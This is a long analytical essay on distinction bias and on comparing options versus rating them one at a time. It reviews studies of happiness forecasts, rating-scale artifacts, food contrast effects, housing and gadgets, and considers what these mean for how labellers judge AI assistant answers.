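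Comparisons are useful partly because raters don't need to share a scale. A lenient rater might give two essays 8 and 7, while a strict one gives them 5 and 3. They agree about which essay is better, but if the lenient rater scores only the worse essay and the strict rater only the better one, the worse essay wins by 7 to 5. One person's standards can also change over time. Shah and colleagues add that people generally find comparing easier and faster than scoring.

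Comparisons may give better estimates than scores, even though scores seem to contain everything that a comparison does and more, since anyone who has two scores can work out which is higher. The obvious objection is based on the data processing inequality, a theorem that no manipulation of data can add information to it. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) points out that this objection assumes that scores and comparisons have the same kind of random error.

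Shah and colleagues tested that assumption with seven tasks, including the one with spelling mistakes. They gave each task to 100 people, randomly assigned either to give a number for each item or to say which of two items had the larger number. They converted the numbers into comparisons. For the taglines and image searches, which had no known correct answers, "error" in the table means how often participants disagreed with each other.

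| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
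| Relevance of image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was faster and produced less error in every task. Differences in leniency can't easily explain this, because Shah and colleagues derived the comparisons from people's answers to consecutive questions, and someone who consistently guesses high still puts items in the right order. They conclude that people don't compare two things by first scoring each and then checking which score is higher.

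Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) later reached a similar conclusion in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, using a formal test of whether two sets of comparisons could come from the same underlying probabilities of one item beating another. The test doesn't assume a formula for those probabilities, such as Bradley and Terry's. In real data, they found that direct comparisons differed significantly from comparisons derived from ratings, but the test doesn't establish which is closer to the truth.

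A comparison with less error may still be less useful than a score, because it doesn't say how much better one item is. Shah and colleagues worked out the consequences in a simplified model. Each of d items has a true quality, and a rater reports either one item's quality or which of two is higher, in both cases with some random error. Given enough judgements, n, the average squared error per item that the best method can guarantee is

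$$\text{with scores: } \frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{with comparisons: between } 0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \text{ and } \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

Here σ_c measures the random error in scores, and σ_o measures the random error in comparisons. The quantity κ is always below 1/4, and it shrinks as the possible gaps in quality grow relative to the error in comparisons. If one item is so much better that everyone picks it, further comparisons provide little information about how much better it is.

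Both methods improve at the same rate as raters provide more judgements, so the choice between them depends on how noisy each is. These formulas guarantee that comparisons win only if σ_o² is less than κ²/5 times σ_c², where κ²/5 is at most 1/80. Comparisons could still win with far more noise, because the upper and lower limits differ by a factor of at least 400,000. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend first collecting both kinds of judgement on a few items with known answers, then using comparisons if their error is low enough.

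This is good evidence that people can often rank things more accurately by comparing them. It doesn't conflict with distinction bias, because someone can rank two options correctly and still overestimate the gap between them, as the loudspeaker buyer did. These experiments also didn't test purely separate evaluation, since participants who gave scores each scored several items. In the tagline task, which is the closest to judging the style of AI answers, comparing reduced disagreement by only two percentage points.

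### Choosing the mode to suit the purpose

In the hiring study, money was the standard for judging which group had chosen better, but many questions have no such standard. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, asked people to judge the ethics of funding different cancer treatments, some with better survival rates and others that caused less suffering. People gave survival more weight when they saw two treatments together than when they saw them one after the other. They may have neglected survival rates that were hard to judge separately, or exaggerated small differences when they saw the treatments together. Lemli and Landy say it is not obvious whether survival or reduced suffering should count more.

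Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, argues that neither separate evaluation nor side-by-side comparison should take precedence over the other. In *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018), he maintains that the experiments on reversals don't settle whether either is reliable. Conversable Economist's post of the same name (2018) quotes his explanation of how each can mislead. People who see one option may ignore something important to their welfare because they can't evaluate it, while people who see two may give too much weight to something unimportant because they can evaluate it.

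Two of his examples have the same structure but seem to call for different verdicts. In the first, one dictionary has 20,000 entries and a torn cover, and another has 10,000 entries and is like new. People pay more for the intact dictionary when they see only one of the two, and more for the larger dictionary when they see both. In the second, one CD changer holds 5 discs with a total harmonic distortion of 0.003%, and another holds 20 discs with a distortion of 0.01%. People know that lower distortion means better sound. They pay more for the 20-disc changer when they see only one of the two, and more for the one with less distortion when they see both.

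In both cases, comparison draws attention to a number that people can't judge on its own. The owner of the smaller dictionary will fail to find words that the larger one contains, even if she never learns that the larger one exists. But the owner of the second CD changer may be unable to hear any difference in the sound. It therefore makes sense to trust comparison for the dictionary, but perhaps not for the CD changer. This conclusion depends on facts about missing words and human hearing, and the reversal in people's preferences isn't enough to establish it.

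Sunstein adds that sellers can exploit either mode. A seller who shows one product can emphasise a good feature that buyers understand and describe a weak feature in terms they can't evaluate. A seller who shows two can invite buyers to compare them on something that sounds important, whether or not it is. The evidence that a second job candidate provides can be manipulated in the same way. In the model that Bohnet and colleagues use, the employer assumes that nobody picked the weaker candidate to make the stronger one look good.

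AI training could produce similar results without anyone intending to manipulate users. Training on reactions to single answers may favour features, such as a confident tone, that please a reader who has nothing to check them against, just as training on comparisons may favour the longer list of exceptions in the lease example. This too is an inference from how people judge options.

Hsee and Zhang make two exceptions to their advice against comparing. One is for things that people will compare when they use them, like the party dress. The other is for choices that aim at something other than a good experience. For example, a college admissions officer should compare applicants because that makes her more likely to find the students with the most academic potential. Hsee and Zhang don't test this claim, but the hiring study later supported it in a similar situation.

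The goal of donating to save lives is also something other than the donor's own experience, so the chocolate study and the charity studies don't contradict each other.

AI answers are harder to classify because users want several things from them at once. The tenant wants the correct notice period and an answer that is clear and pleasant to read. Comparing two answers may help a labeller spot a wrong notice period but also lead her to exaggerate a small difference in tone. If she records only which answer she prefers, nobody can tell whether accuracy or tone decided her choice. Asking her about accuracy and style separately would help, but the developer would still have to decide how much each should count.

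### What the disagreement turns on

Suppose a developer wants the assistant to give, among equally correct answers, the ones that users will find most satisfying. Hsee and Zhang's argument against comparison should be strongest for this purpose, but whether she should act on it depends on four further questions.

1. Do people who see only one option really feel much the same about 80 sales and 240? They may feel quite differently but give similar ratings because they have to decide for themselves what a 7 out of 9 means. In that case, people who compare may be predicting the difference in happiness more accurately than the single ratings suggest.
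2. Do users judge answers without comparing them? The more often they compare, the closer a labeller who sees two answers is to their situation.
3. Does the labeller's exaggeration reach the trained model? A label may record only which answer she preferred, so she could greatly overestimate a difference and still produce the same label as someone who judged it correctly.
4. Would feedback on single answers do better? Even if comparison distorts labels, the developer has to replace them with something, and users who react to one answer may overlook differences that matter to them or reward mistakes they can't see.

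## Whether the missing difference lies in experience or in the rating scale

Hsee and Zhang conclude that selling 240 books would make someone hardly happier than selling 80, because different students gave the two results similar ratings, 7.86 and 7.14 out of 9. That follows only if a 7 means about the same to a student shown a figure of 80 as to one shown a figure of 240. The scale defined 9 as "extremely happy", but each student had to decide how happy that was, and the sales figure she saw may have affected her decision.

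Let h(x) be how happy someone is with a result x when she knows of no other, and let f_x be the rule she uses to turn that happiness into a rating. Her rating is then

$$R(x) = f_x\big(h(x)\big)$$

If students convert happiness into ratings by the same rule whatever their sales figure, equal ratings mean equal happiness. But reading about 240 sales might make one student think of successful poets and reserve a 9 for selling thousands, while reading about 80 might make another think of classmates who sold a dozen. The first student could then be happier than the second and still circle the same number. Random assignment spreads strict and generous raters evenly across the groups, but it can't stop the sales figure itself from making a rater stricter.

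But a modest standard can also make someone happier. The student who thinks of her classmates may be delighted with 80 sales. If so, the standard has changed h, her happiness, and her rating reflects it correctly, as Hsee and Zhang's theory assumes. The objection holds only if the standard changes the number she circles without changing how she feels.

### Rating 9 as larger than 221

In the best-known demonstration of the problem, the psychologist Michael Birnbaum asked people in 1999 to rate how large a number was, from 1 ("very very small") to 10 ("very very large"). Each person rated only one number, and the average rating was higher for 9 than for 221. Birnbaum suggested that 9 brings to mind small numbers, among which it is large, while 221 brings to mind other three-digit numbers, among which it is small. If so, researchers who compare average ratings from different groups may get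 even the order wrong.

Birnbaum's explanation for this result turned out to be mistaken. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, suspected that some people had confused the numbers they were rating with the numbers on the scale. Someone who reads that "10 = very very large" may take this to mean that the number 10 is very large, and so give 9 a 9. She can't do the same with 221. They repeated the study with online workers, and changed only the way some of them answered:

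| How people answered | Average for 9 | Average for 221 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale from 1 to 10, first experiment | 6.10 | 4.51 |
| Slider with no numbers, recorded as 1 to 10 | 2.61 | 3.79 |
| Scale from 1 to 10, second experiment | 6.03 | 4.31 |
| Scale from 1 to 1,000 | 29 | 218 |

The strange result appeared only on the original scale. More than half of the people who rated the number 9 on that scale gave it a rating of exactly 9, and about half of those who rated the number 221 on the longer scale gave it a rating of exactly 221.

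This confusion doesn't affect Hsee and Zhang's studies, because none of the sales figures appears on a scale from 1 to 9 and the students were rating their happiness, not the size of a number.

Leong and colleagues also found two other cases that support Birnbaum's general warning. On the slider, people rated 9 as larger than 009 (2.43 against 1.94), presumably because the zeros made them think of the range of three-digit numbers. They also rated −2 as larger than 2 (2.37 against 1.58), perhaps because −2 made them think of other negative numbers. Nobody believes that −2 is larger than 2, so in this case the ratings don't reflect what people think.

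A similar dispute concerns gambles. Slovic and others found that people rated a gamble with a moderate gain as more attractive when it also included a possible small loss. They attributed this to feeling, while McKenzie and Sher argue that people judge each gamble against others of the same kind, either those with only gains or those that could also lose money.

These studies show that standards can differ between groups, but not that they did in the poem-book study. Once people had a slider, they put 9 and 221 in the right order, even though it had seemed obvious that the two would bring different numbers to mind. Leong and colleagues conclude that researchers have to test which standards an item evokes. A critic of Hsee and Zhang would need evidence that 240 sales makes people think of more successful books than 80 sales does.

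The slider ratings do support the critic on another point. The number 221 is almost 25 times as large as 9, but its average rating was only 1.18 points higher. (This may be reasonable, since both are small next to a million.) Separate ratings can therefore differ only slightly even when people would find the difference between the numbers obvious if they saw both.

### Why 80 sales fell to 3.34

The students who saw all four results may also have used the scale in a misleading way. They expected 240 sales to make them 5.20 points happier than 80, whereas the ratings from students who saw only one result differed by 0.72. Most of that discrepancy comes from the ratings of 80 sales, which differed by 3.80 points between the two groups, while the ratings of 240 differed by only 0.68. Students who saw only the 80 sales rated them 7.14, which left 1.86 points at the top of the scale, too few to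 record the 5.20-point difference the other group predicted. Whether comparison led to overprediction in this study therefore depends mainly on why the students who compared results rated 80 sales at 3.34.

The people who rated all four results may have just spaced them evenly along the scale. Even spacing from 1 to 9 would give ratings of 1, 3.67, 6.33 and 9. The actual averages, from 1.66 for no sales to 8.54 for 240, are all within 0.7 points of these. On this account, 80 sales got a low rating because it was the second-worst result, not because anyone expected to be unhappy with it.

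The sales figures are equally spaced, so a student who expected every additional 80 sales to please her equally would give the same ratings. Unequally spaced figures could separate the two explanations. If the figures were 0, 80, 100 and 240, a student who spaced her ratings evenly would still give the third 6.33, while a student whose happiness rose in proportion to sales would give it about 4.3.

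Another test would change how many results people see. In *Studying the Distinction Cognitive Bias in Information Visualization*, Pires designed an experiment like this with bar charts. In one task, people imagine being a musician and predict how happy they would be with the number of songs they wrote last month. One group sees 4, 8 and 12 songs. A second group also sees 2 and 15, and a third sees all of those plus 6 and 10. Someone who spaced their ratings evenly from 1 to 9 would place 4 and 12 songs 8 points apart with three options, 4 points apart with five, and 5.3 points apart with seven. Pires hypothesizes that the number of options will affect the gaps.

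Students could also have had a good reason to rate 80 sales lower after seeing the other figures. They learned from the list that a student's book of poems might sell 240 copies, which they may not have known. Leong and colleagues point out that people who see several options can draw conclusions about what is normal, so preferences can appear to reverse even if nobody's ranking of the options has changed. A student who lowered her rating for this reason made no mistake, but the same reason can't justify the choice of students who picked chocolates for recipients unaware of the alternative.

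### Differences that the single ratings did register

Hsee and Zhang can reply that people who saw only one option used the scale well when the difference was one of kind. Students who imagined selling no books rated their happiness at 2.18, almost 5 points below those who imagined selling 80. A scale that registers this difference so clearly might be expected to register a difference in degree of happiness too, if there were one. But the scale could still be poor at distinguishing degrees of happiness, especially if most people who are pleased choose a 7 or an 8.

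The word-list study offers a better reply. Students who compared the tasks correctly predicted how much happier 10 positive words would leave people than 10 negative ones. If seeing four tasks had made students stretch their ratings across the scale, they should have exaggerated this difference too. Their average predictions stayed in the middle of the scale, from 3.33 to 6.73, and were far from evenly spaced. The step between the two lists of 10 words was about three times as large as the steps between lists of the same kind. Even spacing could therefore explain at most the results of the book study.

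The version of the book study with grades is harder to interpret, and Hsee and Zhang give no averages for it. The ratings were almost the same whether people saw one grade or all four, so people probably don't always spread out their ratings when they see several options. But both explanations of the flat ratings predict this result. In Hsee and Zhang's view, a student who gets a B knows how good it is and feels accordingly. In the critic's view, every student judges a B against the same A, C and D, so the rule for turning happiness into a number doesn't change from one grade to another.

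The Chinese survey of heating and jewellery may help here, because each person rated both. If people in different cities used different standards for "happy" in general, their temperature ratings should have been as hard to compare across cities as their jewellery ratings. Yet people in warmer homes were happier with the temperature even across cities. A critic would have to argue that standards differed between cities for jewellery but not for temperature. That is possible, since people can judge jewellery only by what others around them own, but then it's difficult to see why that comparison would change their ratings and not their satisfaction.

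### What the statistics leave open

Hsee and Zhang describe students who imagined selling 80, 160 or 240 books as virtually equally happy because the differences in their ratings were not statistically significant. But a non-significant difference does not show that groups are equal, particularly when each has only about 50 people. The average ratings rose in the expected order, from 7.14 for 80 books to 7.57 for 160 and 7.86 for 240. The 0.72-point difference between 80 and 240 was not significant at the usual 5% level, so the matching 95% confidence interval must include zero. Because that interval is centred on 0.72, it must also include 1.44. The data are therefore as compatible with a difference of 1.44 points as with no difference.

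A difference of 1.44 would still be much smaller than the 5.20 points that the other students predicted, so the book study still shows overprediction if the ratings are taken at face value. This criticism is a bigger problem for the other studies, because the predicted differences were smaller. Hsee and Zhang mostly test whether each group's ratings differ between options, and infer overprediction when the difference is significant among people who compared the options but not among people who had only one. The theory, however, is that the first group's difference is larger than the second's, and testing that requires comparing the two differences directly.

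Their published figures allow a rough version of that comparison:

| Difference | Predicted by people who compared | Reported afterwards | Approximate 95% interval for the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 positive words instead of 10 | 0.70 happier | 0.42 less happy | 1.10 less happy to 0.26 happier |
| 25 negative words instead of 10 | 0.67 less happy | 0.02 happier | 0.73 less happy to 0.77 happier |
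| Larger chocolate, people who chose for themselves | 1.29 happier | 0.64 happier | 0.48 less happy to 1.76 happier |

The interval for negative words assumes that those ratings varied about as much as the ratings in the comparison between 10 negative and 10 positive words.

For positive words, the prediction lies well outside the interval, which supports distinction bias. For negative words, it lies just inside, so the extra words may have affected the students who read them about as much as the other students predicted. Similarly, the students who chose for themselves expected the larger chocolate to please them 1.29 points more and reported a difference half that size, but the data are also consistent with their prediction being right. Hsee and Zhang add that writing down predictions may have influenced these students' later ratings.

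The strongest chocolate result comes from students who chose for others. They predicted a difference of 2.20 points in favour of the larger chocolate, but people who received one chocolate rated the larger one 0.29 points lower than the smaller one. If the recipients' ratings varied about as much as the self-choosers' ratings, the interval around that difference would reach only to about 0.8 in favour of the larger chocolate. Sampling error can't easily explain this overprediction.

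To show that two experiences are practically equal, researchers would need to decide beforehand on the smallest difference that matters, then recruit enough people to rule out a difference that large. Health researchers sometimes estimate this threshold by asking patients to rate their condition twice and measuring how much the ratings change among those who say they feel slightly better.

### A larger chocolate with a worse memory

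Mood may also have affected how much participants enjoyed the chocolate in the chocolate study. Those who hadn't made a choice ate either a 15-gram chocolate while writing about a failure or a 5-gram one while writing about a success. Hsee and Zhang asked them to rate the chocolate separately from the task, but recalling a failure may still have reduced enjoyment enough to cancel out the benefit of a larger piece.

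For the larger chocolate to be truly 2.20 points better and still be rated 0.29 points lower, writing about a failure would have to reduce enjoyment of the chocolate by 2.49 points compared with writing about a success. That would be a large effect, more than half of the 4.52-point difference between the ratings of the tasks themselves. A reduction of 1 point seems more believable, and it would mean that the larger chocolate was really 0.71 points better. The choosers would still have overpredicted the effect of size, but the claim that size made no difference would be wrong. Writing about a failure could also have increased enjoyment of the chocolate, if eating it comforted people.

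Two more groups would have settled this, one eating the large chocolate while writing about a success and the other eating the small one while writing about a failure. Hsee and Zhang needed only the combinations that made people choose between a better task and a larger reward. Their noise study has the same limitation, because the quieter noise always came with the ugly picture.

The confound doesn't undermine the finding that people chose the less enjoyable option. Choosers had to pick a task and a chocolate as a pair, and recipients experienced them as a pair, so any effect of the memory on how much they enjoyed the chocolate is part of the experience.

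Differences in standards are also unlikely to explain why recipients rated the success with the small chocolate 3.12 points higher overall. Leong and colleagues cite work by McGraw and others arguing that people judge a possible loss against other losses, which hides how much worse a loss feels than a gain. If people writing about a failure likewise judged it against other unpleasant experiences, they would have rated it too high, and the true gap would be larger. The measurement objection therefore weakens Hsee and Zhang's explanation for the mistaken choice more than it weakens the evidence that people chose wrongly.

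### What happened when others repeated the work

Anvari and colleagues describe their results as mixed support for distinction bias. Online participants who compared the sales figures overpredicted the difference between 80 and 160 sales and between 160 and 240, but not between 0 and 80. The book result is therefore unlikely to be a fluke of 249 students at one university. But the replication can't show what the ratings mean, because repeating the same comparison between groups would reproduce an effect of standards or spacing just as reliably as an effect on happiness.

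For the word study, Anvari and colleagues had people copy and paste the words instead of reading them. Participants who compared the tasks didn't consistently overpredict how much the length of the list would matter. The change in task may partly explain this. Copying 25 words is tedious, and people who compared the lists may have expected that, so they had less reason to predict that 25 positive words would make them happier than 10. The original effect may also have been weak or absent, which would be less surprising for the negative words because the first study could establish little about them.

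The result for imagined book sales held up, but the result for the only real experience that Anvari and colleagues tested did not. They repeated only the first two of the 2004 experiments, so the chocolate result doesn't have the same independent support. The FLoRA Replication Atlas, a database of repeated studies, lists no other replication of Hsee and Zhang's paper, although such a database can be incomplete.

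Related studies of joint and separate evaluation have replicated better. In *Choice Bracketing revisited*, Wong and Feldman (2025) repeated seven older experiments with 896 people in the United States and found support for six, including the study of two programmers. As in the original, people gave experience more weight relative to grades when they saw both candidates. Wong and Feldman published their plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to report only the analyses that worked. In *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) also mostly replicated a 1998 study by Hsee.

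Employers in the programmer study answered with a salary, which is easier to compare across people than the ratings in the poem-book study. Two employers who offer $90,000 mean the same amount, even if they would mean different things by a rating of 7. But employers who see two candidates may also learn something about how many programs a graduate normally writes. Neither replication compared predictions with experience, so neither tests distinction bias itself.

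### Measuring satisfaction without a shared scale

A simple first step would be to repeat the poem-book study with a different scale, as Leong and colleagues did for 9 and 221. If 80 and 240 sales still got similar ratings on an unnumbered slider, the numbers on the original scale could not be responsible for the similarity. But people can bring different standards to a slider too, as the ratings of −2 and 2 showed.

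Researchers could avoid the rating scale by measuring behaviour. The man who bought the ugly loudspeakers moved them to the basement, so we can tell he was dissatisfied without knowing what he means by a 7. Researchers could randomly give people one of two pairs of loudspeakers and record how many hours they listened to them over the following year. With chocolate, they could ask whether people would do the same task again for the same reward. But behaviour doesn't always reflect satisfaction either. Someone who has eaten 15 grams of chocolate may turn down another piece because she is full, and someone who keeps using a product may have no alternative.

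The same weakness affects single ratings of AI answers. Suppose a developer shows one group of tenants the longer lease answer and another group the shorter one, and both groups give an average rating of 4 out of 5. The tenants may have been equally satisfied, or those who saw the longer answer may have expected more from it. Labellers' standards can also drift over a long session of scoring single answers. The developer could also check whether tenants had to ask again about something the answer left out. This measure doesn't depend on how tenants use a five-point scale, but a tenant who never asks again may have given up.

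Asking people about their mood in general would remove some of the difficulty. A person who rates her mood several times a day, without any mention of her house, is less likely to base her ratings on what she expects of a house that size. If people did this before and after moving, researchers could compare how much mood changed among those who moved to a house of 3,000 square feet and among similar people who moved to one of 4,000. This would require a large sample, because many other things affect mood and a larger house may contribute little to it on any given day.

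Having each person try both options would require fewer participants, and one person would probably use the scale more consistently than two strangers would. But *Within-Subjects Designs* (Greenwald, 1976) lists practice, sensitisation and carry-over among the effects that can distort such studies, and notes that a person who receives only one treatment also judges it in a context. Someone who ate the large chocolate last week may remember it when she eats the small one, in which case she is no longer judging the small one separately.

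## Whether people go on comparing after they have chosen

People remember alternatives outside experiments too. A buyer who keeps thinking about the larger house she turned down is still partly in joint evaluation, and the missing space may bother her about as much as she expected. Hsee and Zhang's theory therefore holds only if people mostly stop comparing once they live with one option. In their chocolate study, only the students who had chosen for themselves rated the larger chocolate higher afterwards, which may mean that some people keep comparing.

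### Potato chips beside chocolate or sardines

Morewedge, Gilbert and colleagues (2010), in *Consuming experience*, tested whether an alternative affects people's enjoyment as much as they expect. In the first of five experiments, 45 Harvard students sat in front of potato chips and either Godiva chocolate or canned sardines. Some students predicted how much they would enjoy the chocolate or sardines and then the chips. Others ate the two foods in that order and reported how much they had enjoyed each. Everyone answered by marking a 143-millimetre line that ran from "not at all" to "very much".

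The students who made predictions expected to enjoy the chips much more after sardines (115 mm) than after chocolate (75 mm). The students who ate the chips enjoyed them about equally (94 and 97 mm).

The forecasters might only have been wrong about how the flavours would mix, so in the second experiment people ate the chips before the other food. In the third, either five better foods or five worse ones, including Spam and canned haggis, sat in a corner of the room, and nobody tasted, rated or mentioned them. The last two experiments varied how easily people could compare the foods. The table shows how many millimetres higher people rated the chips with a worse alternative than with a better one.

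| Experiment | Predicted difference | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Other food first, then chips | 41 | −3 |
| 2. Chips first, then other food | 53 | 12 |
| 3. Other foods in the corner | 34 | −10 |
| 4. Other food very different (chocolate or sardines) | 27 | −2 |
| 4. Other food similar (better or worse chips) | 3 | 24 |
| 5. One chip every 15 seconds | 37 | −11 |
| 5. One chip every 45 seconds | 26 | 32 |

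Morewedge and colleagues explain the results by arguing that comparing two things takes attention, and eating leaves people with little to spare. Imagining a chip is less absorbing than eating one, so forecasters also think about the chocolate and assume they will still think about it when they eat. The fifth experiment tested this by slowing people down. When students ate at their normal pace of about one chip every 15 seconds, the other food made no reliable difference to their enjoyment. When they ate about one every 45 seconds, they enjoyed the chips less beside chocolate than beside sardines, much as the forecasters had predicted.

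Forecasters could also underestimate how much they would compare. When the other food was another brand of chips, the students who ate both noticed the contrast, but the forecasters expected hardly any contrast. People in these experiments seem to have been bad at predicting when they would compare, rather than simply expecting to compare too much.

These results are stronger than Hsee and Zhang's theory requires. They assumed that people stop comparing because the alternative is gone, but these students seem to have ignored an alternative that was in front of them. Eating a few chips also leaves little time to get used to them, and chips aren't complicated to use. However, the experiments measured how much a second food changes the enjoyment of the first, which is slightly different from distinction bias. The poem-book study, by contrast, measured how much better one amount feels than another.

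The third experiment also avoids the objection that people who compare options may spread their ratings out along the scale. Each student rated only the chips, so the forecasters could not spread out ratings of different items.

The statistics are less reassuring, because the p-value for the main test in all five experiments fell between .026 and .05, the usual limit for significance. Five studies of a real effect would normally include some much lower p-values, and perhaps a nonsignificant one, so the true effects may well be smaller than the published ones. The groups were also small, with about eight people in each group of the second experiment. An alternative could have changed enjoyment there by 30 mm without the test detecting it, though that would still be well below the 53 mm that forecasters expected.

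Morewedge and colleagues add that eating may take more attention than being satisfied with one's income or home, so people may compare houses more than they compare foods.

### What people remember about contrast

Novemsky and Ratner (2003), in *The Time Course and Impact of Consumers' Erroneous Beliefs*, had already found a similar mistake with jellybeans. People expected to enjoy an ordinary jellybean more after a bad flavour than after a good one, and they overestimated the difference.

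Soon after the tasting, people correctly remembered that there had been no contrast, but they still expected contrast with ice cream and songs. After a long delay, they remembered a contrast they hadn't experienced, unless they had concentrated on their enjoyment during the experience. So a customer who says months later that her purchase disappointed her because the other model was better may be describing what she believes about comparison. She may have thought little about the other model at the time.

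Other researchers regularly find contrast. Zellner, Rohm and colleagues (2003) report in *Compared to what?* that people rated things as less good after very good examples than after neutral ones or none, and that the size of this effect depended on the instructions people were given. In *Disconfirmed hedonic expectations produce perceptual contrast, not assimilation*, Zellner, Strickhouser and Tornow describe contrast as the usual result when people encounter other examples first.

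Similarity between the items may explain part of the disagreement. If people compare mainly within a category, a better brand of chips should reduce enjoyment of an ordinary chip more than chocolate does, as happened in the fourth chip experiment. But two jellybeans are at least as alike as two brands of chips, and with jellybeans people expected more contrast than they felt. Some of the contrast in other studies may also come from how people use the rating scale after an excellent example, rather than from how much they enjoy the next item.

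### Student houses, family homes and gadgets

People live with many of their choices for years, which gives them more time to keep comparing or to stop. Dunn et al. (2011) describe a 2003 study by Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert of student housing at Harvard. Near the end of their first year, students enter a lottery that assigns them to one of 12 houses for the next three years. Some houses are beautiful and central, while others are uglier and further away. Students enter with their closest friends and live with them wherever they end up.

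Just before the lottery, students predicted how happy they would be in each house. When asked directly, they said that location and room size would matter less to their happiness than roommates and a sense of community. Yet their predictions mainly followed the physical features, which varied a lot from house to house. After they moved in, their happiness depended on the quality of their social life and had no detectable relation to the quality of the building. They had overestimated how happy the good houses would make them and how miserable the bad ones would.

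The lottery makes this strong evidence in one respect, because cheerful students couldn't pick the nicer houses. It didn't assign friendships, though, so cheerful students may still have got on better with their roommates. Residents could also easily visit other houses and compare them with their own. If they did, the comparison wasn't enough to make the buildings matter as much as they had predicted.

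The students who compared 12 houses and then lived in one fit Hsee and Zhang's theory, but they may have exaggerated how the house would make them feel for other reasons. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) cite the housing results as an example of the impact bias, the tendency to overestimate how strongly and how long an event will affect one's feelings. Barkan (2024), in *Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting*, names two main causes. One is focalism, or concentrating on the event and forgetting everything else that will affect one's mood. The other is immune neglect, or underestimating one's resilience and ability to adapt. A student could make both mistakes when thinking about a single ugly house, without comparing it with anything.

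Dunn et al. also describe a study of football fans that illustrates focalism. Fans at the University of Virginia expected to be much happier in the days after a big game if their team won than if it lost. The team won, and the next day they were less happy than they had predicted. Other fans, who first imagined hour by hour what they would be doing on the Monday after the game, made more moderate predictions. The exercise reminded them of classes and meals, but nobody told them to stop comparing a win with a loss.

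Researchers could test how much of the error in the housing study came from comparison by asking some students to predict their happiness in one house without mentioning the other 11. If those students exaggerated just as much, comparison would not be the main cause. Hsee and Zhang ran this kind of check in the chocolate study, but it would be harder to stop Harvard students from comparing, because they probably know the reputations of all 12 houses.

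Home buyers make a similar mistake. Odermatt and Stutzer (2020), in *Does the Dream of Home Ownership Rest upon Biased Beliefs?*, used surveys that followed the same people for several years and asked how satisfied with life they expected to be in five years. People who moved into a home they had bought became more satisfied, but they overestimated the long-term gain. Adaptation or focalism could explain this even if comparing homes played no part. The survey question was about life in general, so we can't tell whether buyers exaggerated the value of a particular feature, such as a bigger kitchen, or of owning a home at all.

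People may end up disliking the features that attracted them to an electronic gadget. Thompson, Hamilton and Rust (2005) found in *Feature Fatigue* that before using a product, people care more about what it can do, and after using it, they care more about how easy it is to use. In one of their studies, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Which Features Increase Customer Retention?*, participants were at first more inclined to choose a digital video player with 21 features than one with seven. Rust told Entrepreneur, in *Create a Product Your Customers Will Want*, that even the most tech-savvy students preferred the simplest devices after trying them.

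Distinction bias probably isn't the main cause here, although the case resembles the loudspeaker story. Someone who can't find the pause button is annoyed whether or not she has ever seen a simpler player. Hsee and Zhang would count the difference between an easy product and a maddening one as a difference in kind, which people shouldn't overpredict when they compare. Their theory can explain why 21 features looked so much better than seven, but not why buyers failed to foresee the frustration, which they could hardly judge from a list. On a page from the University of Maryland's Smith School (2006), Rust advises shoppers to try a product out and to compare several before buying. Comparing would do little harm if the buyer had used each product long enough to find out whether it was frustrating.

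Too many features can hurt a company's profits as well as its customers' happiness. In Thompson and colleagues' mathematical model of those profits, the number of features that attracts the most first-time buyers is too high and can reduce what each customer is worth over time. The more the company depends on later sales, the fewer features it should include.

### What brings the alternative back

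The chip experiments suggest that people compare more when the alternative is similar and when they have attention to spare. A new owner who has just turned down an almost identical house may well keep comparing the two on a quiet evening. After a year of work and school runs, she may rarely think about the house she turned down.

People can compare what they chose with what others own, without having to remember the options they rejected. Morewedge and colleagues cite research in which many people would rather earn $45,000 while everyone else earned $40,000 than earn $50,000 while everyone else earned $55,000. People who choose the lower salary are giving up $5,000 a year for a comparison they expect to keep making. Some of them may be right, since neighbours' possessions did seem to matter in the Chinese jewellery survey. In that case, comparing jewellery in the shop would be a reasonable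 way to predict how wearing it among neighbours will feel.

People also tend to compare a new product with the familiar one it replaces. Hsee and Raegan Tennant found that people who moved from a medium e-reader screen to a large one were happier at first, but that the happiness faded, according to Chicago Booth. Perhaps they gradually forgot the smaller screen and went from joint to separate evaluation, or perhaps they remembered it but got used to the larger one. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by briefly giving people back their old e-readers. If people enjoyed the large screen again afterward, the comparison had faded and could be revived.

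Being able to change a choice may also affect satisfaction, even if nobody changes it. In a study that Dunn et al. describe, people picked an art poster to take home. Half of them could exchange it at any time in the next month, and half could not. Those who had to keep their poster came to like it more than they had before choosing, while those who could exchange it did not. People expect to be equally happy either way. The study doesn't establish that those who could exchange their poster kept comparing it with the others.

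### Assistants that users can compare

People who use an AI assistant can get an alternative answer at any time. A tenant who asks about her lease can regenerate the answer or paste the question into another company's assistant. She then has two answers that are about as easy to compare as two brands of chips. If she does this often, a labeller's preference may predict hers quite well.

But it is hard to know how often users compare answers. A developer can count how many answers users regenerate, but not how many of those users read both versions. Someone may regenerate an answer because the first was useless, and never look at the first again. The developer also can't see the answers users get from a rival's assistant. People who use several assistants may use each for a different task, such as one for code and another for letters, and so rarely see two answers to the same question.

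Most of the time, the tenant probably reads one answer and thinks about her lease. If reading for a purpose takes up attention as eating does, she will have little left to wonder how another assistant might have worded it. This is a guess, because the food studies did not involve reading.

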